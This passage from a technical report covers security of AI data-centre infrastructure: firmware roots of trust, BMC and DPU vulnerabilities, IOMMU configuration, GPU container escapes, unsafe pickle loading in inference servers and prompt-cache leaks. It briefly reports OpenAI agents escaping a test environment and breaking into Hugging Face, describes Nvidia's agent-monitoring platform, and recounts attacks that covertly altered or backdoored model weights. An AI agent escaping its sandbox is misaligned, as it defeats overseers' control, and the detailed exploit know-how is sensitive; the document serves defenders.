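Caliptra is an open design for a security core from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chipmakers build the core into larger chips, such as CPUs and accelerators, instead of placing it beside them on the board. The core verifies its own firmware, checks that firmware's version against fuses, and records measurements of the larger chip's firmware. In its original form, it does not guard the board's flash, so the chipmaker has to supply much of the logic for loading and recovering other firmware. Anyone can examine the published circuits and code,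 but doing so does not prove a particular chip matches them.

The external controller on some Nvidia boards, Microchip's CEC1736, is closer to Titan, since it is a separate chip that checks firmware in flash.

| | Titan | Caliptra | External controller on Nvidia boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Separate chip on the board | Inside a CPU, accelerator or other chip | Separate chip on the board |
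| Main job | Check start-up firmware before the server runs it | Check its own firmware and measure the rest of the chip's | Check GPU firmware in flash and manage updates |
| Design | Google's own | Open | Microchip's, with firmware for Nvidia's boards |

Someone with physical access may be able to tamper with the wiring between a separate chip and the processor it guards. An internal root of trust removes that wiring but cannot stop a BMC elsewhere on the board from starting, so the two can work together. Thiergart and colleagues call for an integrated root of trust in the accelerator, with its own identity and secure key storage. Open designs for the separate chip are less complete. In June 2026, OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, a specification page for an open root of trust, still had "TBD" under the headings for the resiliency of the root of trust itself and of connected devices.

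### Implants that attackers have used

LoJax was a malicious module that attackers added to the UEFI firmware, which let it survive a change of hard disk. ESET attributed it to Sednit, the hacking group also known as APT28. To install it, the attackers needed administrator rights on the operating system and a machine whose flash protection was off, badly configured or vulnerable to a known flaw in older chipsets. Correct write protection would have blocked this method of installation. The remedy was to rewrite the flash with clean firmware, or to replace the board if its protection could not be fixed.

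MoonBounce was harder to notice. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported in 2022 that it had found the implant in one machine's flash. The attackers had altered an existing part of the UEFI firmware instead of adding a module, and the malicious code passed into Windows through memory without leaving files on the disk. Kaspersky linked the implant to the group APT41 but could not establish how the attackers had installed it. Boot Guard can detect such a change if the manufacturer has enabled it and included the altered component in its checks.

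In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described an implant it called iLOBleed, which infected iLO, the BMC in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The implant blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded, so an administrator who relied on the BMC's own interface could believe the server was clean. Removing this kind of implant requires a way to write and check the flash that does not depend on the compromised controller.

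These cases show that attackers can build and use firmware implants, but not how common they are. None involved an AI accelerator. Few organisations inspect their firmware, so the small number of public reports is weak evidence that implants are rare.

### Supermicro's signature checks

An update process can require a valid signature and still accept malicious code. In January 2025 Supermicro, which makes many AI servers, disclosed such a flaw in its BMC firmware (CVE-2024-10237), which Nvidia's security researchers had found. The BMC decided which parts of an update to check by reading a table inside the update. An attacker could change that table so that the signature still appeared valid but no longer covered all the code the BMC would run.

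The attacker needed administrator access to the BMC. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes how an attacker exploiting a later version of the flaw could instead trick a legitimate administrator into installing the altered file. In either case, the attacker could gain lasting control of the BMC and reach the host's operating system.

Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported a way around the first fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). The BMC root of trust on one affected board was supposed to stop altered firmware at start-up, but it checked only the boot loader, so Ivanov's modified kernel still ran. The board also accepted older firmware.

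Supermicro's next fixes failed as well, which led to CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. It released patches for both in January 2026, about a year after the original disclosure. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) examined the new code on two boards and concluded that it blocks the whole class of attack. The BMC now limits where the signed parts of an update may be, so an attacker can no longer choose what the signature covers.

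Two weaknesses remained on the boards that Ivanov examined. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, so signatures on the vulnerable versions were still valid. The new code rejects those versions because their layout breaks the new rules. This works but is more fragile than a version counter. On one board, the new checks also run in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in the isolated environment that did the earlier checking. An attacker with full control of that operating system might be able to bypass them.

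The two flaws disclosed in September 2025 have medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) reproduces a US government assessment of CVE-2025-7937 from the same month, which lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as "total". A medium score may understate the risk to a company that rents out whole servers, if its customers can gain administrator access to the BMC. Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws and so benefits from publicity about them, but Supermicro confirmed the findings.

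### Cleaning a server between customers

A bare-metal customer rents a whole server, without the provider's hypervisor underneath, and could leave an implant for the next customer. The implant could hide in the UEFI firmware or the BMC, and Guo and Tomlinson also list network cards, GPUs and storage controllers.

In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether changes to a server's firmware would persist after the server was returned to IBM's cloud service. Its researchers rented a server, changed one bit in the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC), added a BMC user account and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. IBM said it would reinstall BMC firmware, erase the logs and change the passwords between customers.

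A thorough cleaning has to cover both data that the last customer left behind and code that could harm the next one.

| Component | Erase or reset | Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | All customer data, including hidden or reserved areas | Drive firmware |
| Host | Memory, UEFI settings and keys the customer added | UEFI firmware, Secure Boot keys and boot order |
| BMC | Accounts, passwords, logs and network settings | Firmware in both the active and spare slots |
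| Accelerators | HBM, other memory and customer settings | Firmware and operating mode |
| DPU and network cards | Operating system, stored credentials and network rules | Firmware and option ROMs |

The BMC usually keeps running on standby power when the server is off, so the operator has to restart it separately or cut the power completely to clear its memory. The operator should then install known good firmware through a trusted route, such as a separate root-of-trust chip, and check the installed firmware against reference hashes. Checking the version number a component reports is not enough, because a compromised component can report a false one. If a device has no independent way to check its firmware, the operator has to trust the device, replace it or stop customers from changing its firmware.

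The operator should also confirm that nobody has swapped a component. A NIST practice guide shows how to check a computer's parts against information that the manufacturer stored in the device. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises GPU checks before and after each lease, using what the company says is a database of more than 15 million known good firmware images. The document is sales material and gives no detection rates.

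Preventing firmware changes is easier than finding them afterwards. Amazon says a security chip in its Nitro servers blocks the customer's CPU from writing to the firmware flash, even on bare-metal machines. The customer still has full use of the CPU, but Amazon controls the firmware and updates it through separate hardware.

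## Management controllers, network processors and direct memory access

Amazon's Nitro chips protect a server and are outside the customer's control. An attacker who compromises a baseboard management controller (BMC) or data processing unit (DPU) gains a similar position. Both run outside the host's operating system, so security software on the host cannot inspect them, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove malware from them.

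### What a BMC or DPU can do to the host

In *Lights Out*, HD Moore (2026) notes that the BMC responds on the network before any host firmware has run and after the host has shut down. One BMC login can give an attacker control of the host's power, firmware, keyboard and screen, and let them attach a disk image that appears to the host as a USB drive. The attacker can then boot the server from their own operating system and read any unencrypted disk without knowing any of the host's passwords.

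The BMC may have its own network port or share the host's. If they share a port, the host's firewall rules also control access to the BMC. A BMC whose configuration resets can pick up an address on whatever network it is plugged into, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. Moore blames such mistakes for many of the BMCs now open to the internet.

Some BMCs can also read host memory. In 2019 researchers used iLO4, an HPE controller, to read the NotPetya malware's keys out of a locked host. The controller had a 16 MB window onto the host's memory and needed no software on the host. Moore found such access harder to get on the ASPEED chips in Supermicro servers, where the host's IOMMU can block it.

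Attacks can also go from the host to the BMC. On many servers, a program with administrator rights on the host can send commands to the BMC through an internal channel that requires no password. The program could use this channel to create a BMC account and then attack other machines on the management network. This matters most for bare-metal rental, where every customer has administrator rights on the host. Moore notes that providers disable the channel.

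Whoever controls a DPU can read or change any unencrypted network or storage data that passes through it. Nvidia's BlueField cards have their own Secure Boot, start-up image and BMC. The BMC can write the start-up image, according to Nvidia's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide*. Nvidia presents this separation as a strength because monitoring and network rules on the card keep working after an attacker has taken over the host, but the separation would also hide malware on the card.

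### How an IOMMU confines a device

In a typical DMA transfer, the driver gives a network card the address of a buffer, and the card writes incoming data there and then signals that the data has arrived. Without an IOMMU, the card uses physical memory addresses, and nothing checks that an address belongs to the buffer.

The IOMMU makes this check using page tables, which the operating system or hypervisor fills in for each device. Memory consists of pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Each DMA request carries the device's identifier, which the IOMMU uses to find that device's tables. Suppose they contain these entries:

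| Page the device requests | Physical page | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | Read and write |
| 3 | 91 | Read only |
| 4 | None | None |

The device sends a write to address 8,292, which is 2 × 4,096 + 100, or byte 100 of page 2. The IOMMU replaces page 2 with physical page 50 and sends the write to 50 × 4,096 + 100 = 204,900. It would block a write to page 3 and any access to page 4. The device cannot address a physical page missing from its tables.

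An IOMMU cannot prevent a device from misusing pages it is permitted to access. A DPU that loads weights from storage into host memory needs write access to the pages that will hold them, so a compromised DPU could alter the weights as it delivers them. Several common configurations also leave much more memory open to devices.

| Configuration | Why the path stays open | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off | Nothing checks addresses | Turn it on in the firmware and the kernel |
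| Passthrough mode | Devices can reach all physical memory, which saves time on lookups | Give each device its own restricted tables |
| No protection early in start-up | Devices can use DMA before the operating system fills in the tables | Have the firmware enable the IOMMU first |
| Delayed clean-up | The IOMMU keeps using a cached entry for a short time after the kernel deletes it | Use strict mode, which clears the cache at once |
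| Direct transfers between devices | Data can cross a PCIe switch without reaching the IOMMU | Make the switch send transfers through the IOMMU |
| Device-supplied translations | Some devices may mark an address as already translated | Allow this only for devices the operator trusts |

Making two of these settings stricter may slow training or serving on AI servers. Operators use passthrough mode and direct data exchange between network cards and accelerators for speed.

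The gap early in start-up comes from the motherboard's firmware. SecurityWeek has reported that motherboards from ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI were vulnerable to DMA attacks at that stage. An attacker who controls the BMC may also be able to create a gap by changing the host's firmware settings and restarting the host. Some attacks on GPU memory succeed even when the IOMMU is configured correctly.

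### Nvidia's study of BMC firmware

Nvidia's security researchers showed how much of this an attacker could do through one BMC. They examined an AMI firmware package that many data centre servers use, working from a device image without the source code. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities, for which the team developed nine working exploits. Alexander Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented the work in 2023.

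One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC during a login attempt, before the firmware checked the password. The firmware copied the login input into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. It also lacked defences that are standard elsewhere, such as a randomised memory layout, so the flaw was easy to exploit. Through another interface, an attacker with valid BMC credentials could access the user database, which held encrypted passwords alongside the keys to decrypt them.

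The researchers then used the BMC's remote console to change the host's start-up parameters and obtained a command line on the host without any host password. Secure Boot was already off on that machine, so they also tested whether the BMC could disable it. They disabled it through an exposed interface that let the BMC write directly to the host's firmware flash. A password on the UEFI settings would block the ordinary way of changing them but probably not a direct write to the flash. A root-of-trust chip could block unauthorised writes to the flash.

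AMI issued fixes to its customers after Nvidia reported the flaws. Server manufacturers then had to build those fixes into their own firmware, and operators had to install the updated firmware.

### CVE-2024-54085, the first BMC flaw on the US exploited list

A worse flaw, CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, spread through the same supply chain. It affected Redfish, a web-based standard for managing servers. An attacker who could reach the BMC over the network needed no password, because the firmware relied on part of the web request that anyone can forge. Maruccia reported in *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and warned that owners could not assume their hardware vendor had released a patch.

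On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Moore calls it the first BMC flaw on that list. The listing is strong evidence of real attacks, but it does not show how many there were or whether they hit AI servers. Attackers had also used BMCs before then. Moore cites the JungleSec ransomware in 2018 and the iLOBleed implant.

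### Password hashes that a BMC gives to strangers

Many BMCs also accept IPMI 2.0, a management protocol from 2004. Its login process leaks a hash derived from the password (CVE-2013-4786). Before the client has proved its identity, the BMC sends a code of this form:

code = HMAC(password, session values || username)

HMAC is a hash function that uses a key, here the password. The attacker knows everything else in the formula, so one reply is enough to test any number of password guesses on another computer. These guesses never reach the BMC, so it records no failed logins and locks no account. Manufacturers cannot patch the flaw without breaking the standard, which requires this reply.

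In May 2026 the Israeli security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs answering IPMI requests on the public internet, and 24,650 of them gave out a password hash before login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Attackers could recover the passwords behind about a third of the hashes by using public word lists or predictable factory formats.

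A unique factory password may not protect a management controller. Supermicro's passwords consist of 10 capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) combinations. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in one hour. At the same speed, trying every 16-letter password would take 26⁶ hours, or about 35,000 years. Lava recovered factory passwords from two servers at a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU machines and permits such testing. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

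### Moore's 2026 disclosures

Moore looked for new flaws in the same login process and in other BMC software. He used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, then tested the suspected flaws in emulators and on nine physical servers. He confirmed 123 flaws, 23 of them of critical or high severity, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors.

Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four attack chains on three vendors' software give an attacker administrator access without one. In some cases the BMC accepted login messages in the wrong order and then checked the password proof against leftover or fixed data. One of Supermicro's attempts to stop the hash leak relied on a built-in password, which created another way to bypass the login.

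Moore scanned public addresses and compared them with a sample of internal company networks.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the population | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without credentials through flaws known earlier | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open without credentials once the new flaws are included | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Gave out a password hash | 18.6% | 47.4% |

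Network World reports that the exposed share rose from about 8% to 21% on the internet and from roughly 12% to a third on internal networks. Moore's conference talk gives different figures, but both sets show a large increase and worse exposure inside companies. The internet total includes decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers, so the share of real devices at risk is probably higher. Decoys made up about a fifth of the addresses that answered a closely related scan. Moore co-founded runZero, which sells tools for finding exposed devices. The internal figures come from its customers and may not represent AI data centres.

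The affected software includes OpenBMC, an open-source project. Moore says Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia and large cloud companies use it. On 15 September 2026, runZero published details of critical flaws in OpenBMC's version of IPMI, as *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced. The flaws allow an attacker to bypass the login or gain higher privileges. Because vendors share this code, a single fix can help many of them, but a flaw leaves many kinds of server exposed until they all install the fix.

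Moore found that gaining administrator access to the BMC was easier than using that access to reach host memory. An attacker may not need to reach host memory, since a BMC administrator can already use the host's console and choose what it boots.

### A boot bypass on the BlueField-3 DPU

At the CanSecWest conference in 2026, Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium demonstrated a bypass of UEFI Secure Boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*. They used it to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit, then launched a DMA attack on the host's memory from the card.

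A bootkit on the DPU could survive reinstallation of the host. The host's Secure Boot would not detect it, because the host's firmware does not check the code that the DPU's processors run. The conference abstract gives neither the attacker's starting access nor a fix. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how easily an attacker could carry it out.

Customers may also be able to attack the DPU from their virtual machines. In July 2026 Nvidia disclosed CVE-2026-65094, a BlueField-3 flaw with a severity score of 9.0. Cyber Security News (2026) describes an attack in which a virtual machine user could run code on the affected system. The flaw is in software that presents virtual network devices to customers, so a provider cannot protect the DPU simply by hiding its management port.

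### Eclypsium's altered weights

In October 2026 Eclypsium showed that an attacker who reaches memory through a DPU could tamper with a model. Its researchers remotely changed a model's weights on an Nvidia computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

The attacker generally had to be on a network with access to a DPU or BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. From the DPU, the attacker could read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Eclypsium said the attack took less than a minute and gave the model's user no sign of it. The company believes that states such as China, Russia or the US could use the method against a chosen target, and that it could work on other manufacturers' hardware.

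In one test, the altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to hospital. The report does not name the model or give the frequency of such answers. It is also unclear how well the altered model still handled unrelated questions, which would affect how long an attacker could avoid notice.

Neither secure boot nor a signature on the weight file would catch this change, because the file on disk stays the same. An operator could hash the weights in memory again or regularly ask the model a fixed set of test questions. But malicious code on the host could falsify the hash, and the test questions might miss a change that affects only one topic.

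Nvidia told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It said strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how operators configure them. The two positions are compatible because the demonstration applies an old method to a model's answers.

CNN asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings, and both found them credible. Joe FitzPatrick said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called the technique a general attack path on modern infrastructure and said solutions had to start much deeper in the system. Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring for AI data centres, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The experts'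 agreement makes the basic mechanism more believable, but nobody has yet reported independently reproducing the results.

### Closing the paths to memory

The first defence is to keep attackers from reaching the controllers. In Guo and Tomlinson's reference design, BMCs connect to the management zone through a separate network. Moore's figures for internal networks suggest that one large management network is not enough, because a single compromised BMC could attack all the others. He recommends giving each BMC a dedicated port and, where possible, its own virtual network. His first recommendation is to turn IPMI off. Where operators still need it, a long random password and an unusual username make the leaked hash far less useful.

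Operators also need to lock the settings that controllers can change. They can set a UEFI password, close the internal channel between host and BMC, and block the BMC's direct writes to the host's flash. On BlueField cards, they can use a mode that stops the host from reconfiguring the DPU. Configuration backups need signatures, just as firmware updates do. Moore found a BMC that accepted an altered backup without checking its authenticity, which let an attacker run code at every start, even after a factory reset.

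If an attacker still takes over a controller, the IOMMU limits the damage. It has to be on before the first device can use DMA, and each device's tables should map only the buffers that device needs. Operators should check these settings on running servers, because an update or reset can change them. Memory encryption also keeps a device from reading protected data in plaintext.

Operators also need evidence of what each controller is running. The host's measured boot record usually leaves out BMC and DPU firmware, so those controllers need their own attestation, which a machine outside the server should check. Moore found that the BMC accepted whatever components reported about themselves over the internal bus that connects it to network cards and power supplies. The SPDM standard lets components sign such reports, which helps detect replaced parts and altered firmware.

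### Nvidia's September 2026 security platform

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which uses the DPU as a safeguard. It mainly addresses a different problem, AI agents that act beyond their instructions. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies were using the platform at launch.

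Nvidia's safety platform has two parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell, an open-source program, runs each agent in an isolated environment. The operator lists the files, networks, tools and credentials the agent may use, and OpenShell enforces those limits while the agent works, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. Sentry runs on BlueField DPUs and monitors agents separately. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano said it could isolate a suspicious agent "in milliseconds", according to NDTV's *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'*. He also said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach, but no outside test has confirmed this.

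The features Nvidia has publicised for its new platform control agents' actions but do not restrict DMA or attest the BMC, although CNN described the platform as also guarding against hardware attacks. Sentry runs on the DPU, so it should keep working if an agent takes over the host. An attacker who controls the DPU could probably disable Sentry, so operators who rely on it have to secure the DPU's start-up and management port first.

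## Separating privileges among tenants, containers, drivers and serving software

DPUs and BMCs are dangerous partly because they have more access than most of their work requires. Much of the software that answers prompts has the same problem. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires, so an attacker who takes over one program gains little beyond it. Operators also apply this principle to tenants, the customers who share their machines.

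### One request and the access it requires

When a customer sends a prompt to a hosted model, a web front end checks the customer's credentials and usage limits. A scheduler picks a server with spare capacity and groups the request with others, because accelerators are more efficient when they process several requests at once. The serving process on that server converts the text to tokens, runs the model and returns the answer. It uses the accelerator through the driver, and a hypervisor may run underneath.

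| Component | What it needs | What it should be denied |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Customer credentials, prompts and answers | Weights, decryption keys, accelerators |
| Scheduler | The size of each request and the load on each server | Weights, and the text of prompts where possible |
| Serving process | Read access to the weights, its own accelerators, current prompts | Changing the stored weights, internet access, administrator rights |
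| Driver | Control of the accelerator and the memory it uses | Other tenants' memory, storage credentials |
| Hypervisor | Control of CPUs, memory and devices | Tenants' plaintext data and keys |

The restrictions in the upper rows are easier to enforce. For example, an operator can put the front end on a separate machine with no connection to the stored weights. But the driver normally runs in the kernel and can read whatever the kernel can. A hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs unless confidential computing prevents it.

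Serving programs often combine several roles. A simple installation may run the web interface, the scheduler and the model on one machine under one user account, so an attacker who takes over the web interface can usually read the weight files too. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and its right to make a request, even inside the data centre.

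### What tenants still share

Containers that use a GPU share the host's kernel and GPU driver. The driver is a large piece of privileged code that accepts commands from all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker inside one needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a shared device to reach another tenant.

Tenants can share a GPU by taking turns on it, which is called time-sharing. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature instead divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own cores, memory and share of the main cache. An 80 GB H100 can provide seven partitions of about 10 GB each. With whole-GPU assignment, the hypervisor gives a virtual machine an entire GPU and uses the IOMMU to restrict the GPU's memory access to that machine's memory.

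| Arrangement | What separates tenants | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on a time-shared GPU | The kernel and the driver | Kernel, driver, GPU caches and firmware |
| Virtual machines on a time-shared GPU | The hypervisor and its GPU software | Hypervisor, GPU caches and firmware |
| Virtual machines with MIG partitions | The hypervisor and divisions in the GPU's hardware | Hypervisor, GPU firmware, PCIe connection, some address-translation hardware |
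| Virtual machines with whole GPUs | The hypervisor and the IOMMU | Hypervisor, host firmware, BMC, sometimes links between GPUs |

MIG also works with containers, but the containers still share the host's kernel and driver. Giving each tenant a whole GPU provides the cleanest separation in the table, but it leaves capacity idle when a tenant has little work.

Partitions are of little use for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters does not fit on even a whole accelerator, so its owner will usually take a whole server. The customers who send prompts to that model then share one serving process. The serving software has to keep their data apart, because a hypervisor cannot separate customers within a single process.

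### The 2025 escape from GPU containers

Programs in a container need access to the host's GPU driver. The Nvidia Container Toolkit sets up this access when the container starts, and part of it runs on the host with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how that part accepted settings from the container image (CVE-2025-23266). An attacker who wrote the image could use those settings to run code with full control of the host.

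The attacker only had to start a container on the server or persuade someone else to run an altered image. The server did not have to be reachable from the internet. On a shared server, the attacker could then steal or change other customers' data and models. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Nvidia's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), also listed denial of service as a possible result.

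Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and Nvidia published its advisory in July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the optional feature that contained the flaw. Sources disagree about version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, the Nvidia software that installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists it as vulnerable, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as fixed, so operators should check the version of the toolkit itself.

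Wiz had found a similar escape in the toolkit in 2024 (CVE-2024-0132). In July 2026 Nvidia disclosed another serious flaw, CVE-2026-24260, with a severity score of 8.5. An attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates the attack as complex but says it requires only low privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw, and Red Hat offers no workaround for earlier versions.

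Wiz advises against relying on containers alone, and the record supports this advice, although Wiz sells cloud security products. If each tenant has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container gains control of a machine that contains only that tenant's work. The attacker would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach other tenants.

### Triton's shared memory

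An attacker may not need to run a container if the serving program accepts requests from the network. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's open-source program for serving models (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). Together, they could let an attacker with network access and no password take over the server.

Triton lets clients exchange large inputs and outputs through shared memory, which is faster than sending them over the network. An error message disclosed the name of a memory region that Triton used internally, and the sharing feature did not check whether a region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore read and change data meant only for Triton's own processes. Wiz said this could lead to full control of the server and the theft of its models, but did not publish the details of the final step. Nvidia fixed the flaws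 in version 25.07, released in August 2025.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) records another Triton flaw, which lets attackers bypass authentication in every version before 26.03 and has a severity score of 9.8. A US government assessment in the same record listed no known exploitation in May 2026 but classed the attack as one that could be automated. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists five further flaws that Nvidia announced in August and fixed in version 26.06. The worst could stop the service, and two medium-severity flaws could let an attacker run code.

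### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Many flaws in other serving programs come from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains an object's data and instructions for rebuilding the object. One instruction can call a function by name, with arguments from the file. Ordinary files use this to rebuild tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a layer's weights, but an attacker can write a file that calls a function to run commands on the computer.

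Python carries out these instructions while it loads the file. Inspecting the object afterwards is too late, because the malicious code has already run with all the privileges of the program that loaded it.

For years, PyTorch users usually saved weights in a pickle-based format. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch's loader has by default allowed only a limited set of functions. A list of allowed functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which must include every dangerous function to be effective. SGLang, an open-source serving program, used a list of forbidden functions, and CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that attackers could bypass it (CVE-2026-15969). Scanning downloaded files has a similar weakness. Researchers at F5 Labs, a security research group, warned that a clean scan by a model repository does not guarantee safety, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight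 AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face created, leaves out instructions altogether. A file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file.
3. The remaining bytes contain the numbers.

A tensor with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers needs 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes, so its header entry might place it at bytes 0 to 12 of the data. If the entry listed 20 bytes, the loader would reject the file. The format has no way to name a function or make the loader call one.

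A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file cause harm. A model may also come with other files that the serving program trusts. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, another widely used serving program, that let a malicious model published on Hugging Face run code on a server that loaded it. vLLM's check against this was an assertion, a type of test that Python skips in optimised mode. Version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw.

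Safetensors also cannot show whether someone has changed a model's weights. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Detecting such a change requires a signature or a trusted hash of the original file.

### The same unsafe code in several inference servers

A large model runs as multiple processes that exchange messages, often across machines. Oligo Security found that several serving programs used pickle for these messages and accepted them without authentication. Anyone who could connect to the right network port could run code on the server. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved.

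The flaw spread because developers copied code between projects. The vulnerable SGLang file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

| Software | State of the fix when Oligo published in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only format |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added an authentication tag to each message |
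| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None |

The severity of these flaws depended heavily on the installation. The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo called the vLLM flaw critical, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) scores it 8.0 and reports that it affected only systems that spread a model across several hosts using an old engine, which was already off by default. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, but only some clearly belonged to AI servers, so the count is weak evidence of how many models were at risk.

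Similar flaws kept appearing in 2026. In February LightLLM, another serving program, received a score of 9.3 for unpickling messages from anyone who could connect, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). SGLang had a series of them:

| CERT/CC notice | What the attacker needed | Fix listed in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, revised in April | Network access, with one of two optional features on | Version 0.5.10, in the April revision |
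| May 2026 | Network access, with the mode for generating images or other media on | None |
| 16 July 2026 | Network access, with a backup feature for large models on | None |
| 30 July 2026 | Network access and no password, in most cases | None |

In the May case, the scheduler listened on every network interface by default, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). The 30 July notice included a flaw that did not involve pickle (CVE-2026-15978). If the operator had set no API keys, anyone who could reach SGLang's functions for sending weights between servers could copy the whole model. SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) notes that pickle was still the default. It advises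 operators to turn that setting off and keep the service off untrusted networks.

Network settings can also mislead operators. vLLM's documentation says traffic between its machines must stay on a secured network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a PyTorch component that listened on all interfaces even when vLLM gave it a single address. PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM added its own restriction. Operators should check which ports are open on a running server.

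### Leftover data and shared caches

A tenant can sometimes read another tenant's data without breaking into any program. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast area inside the processor, before the next program used it. An attacker who could run a program on the same GPU could read the data an earlier program had left there.

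On one AMD GPU, the researchers recovered about 181 MB of data for each answer from a model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. They did not find the flaw in the Nvidia GPUs they tested. Manufacturers responded with new drivers, firmware or chips that clear the memory. Resetting a GPU does not necessarily clear its HBM, so operators should rely on a reset to do so only if the manufacturer guarantees that it will.

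Serving programs create another form of sharing when they cache their intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them for later prompts that begin with the same text. If a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second, a new 2,000-token prompt delays the start of the answer by 0.2 seconds, while a cached one adds almost no delay. A tenant who measures this delay can learn whether somebody else recently sent a prompt that began with the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Stanford researchers reported that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared such caches between users.

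The serving program can prevent this by hashing a secret for each tenant into the label it uses to look up cached results:

label = H(tenant secret || prompt tokens)

Two tenants with the same prompt then get different labels and never share an entry. The operator loses some speed, because it has to process common text, such as standard instructions, once for each tenant.

Hardware caches can also leak information between tenants. In 2022, researchers using an Nvidia DGX-1 showed that a program on one GPU could time its access to another GPU's cache over NVLink and learn details of the model running there, such as the number of neurons in a layer. Another group reported in 2023 that MIG partitions on an A100 shared a cache for address translations, which two cooperating programs could use to pass messages between partitions. Neither group copied a model's weights. Giving one tenant all the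 GPUs connected by NVLink prevents both kinds of leak between tenants.

### A layout that keeps weights away from the front end

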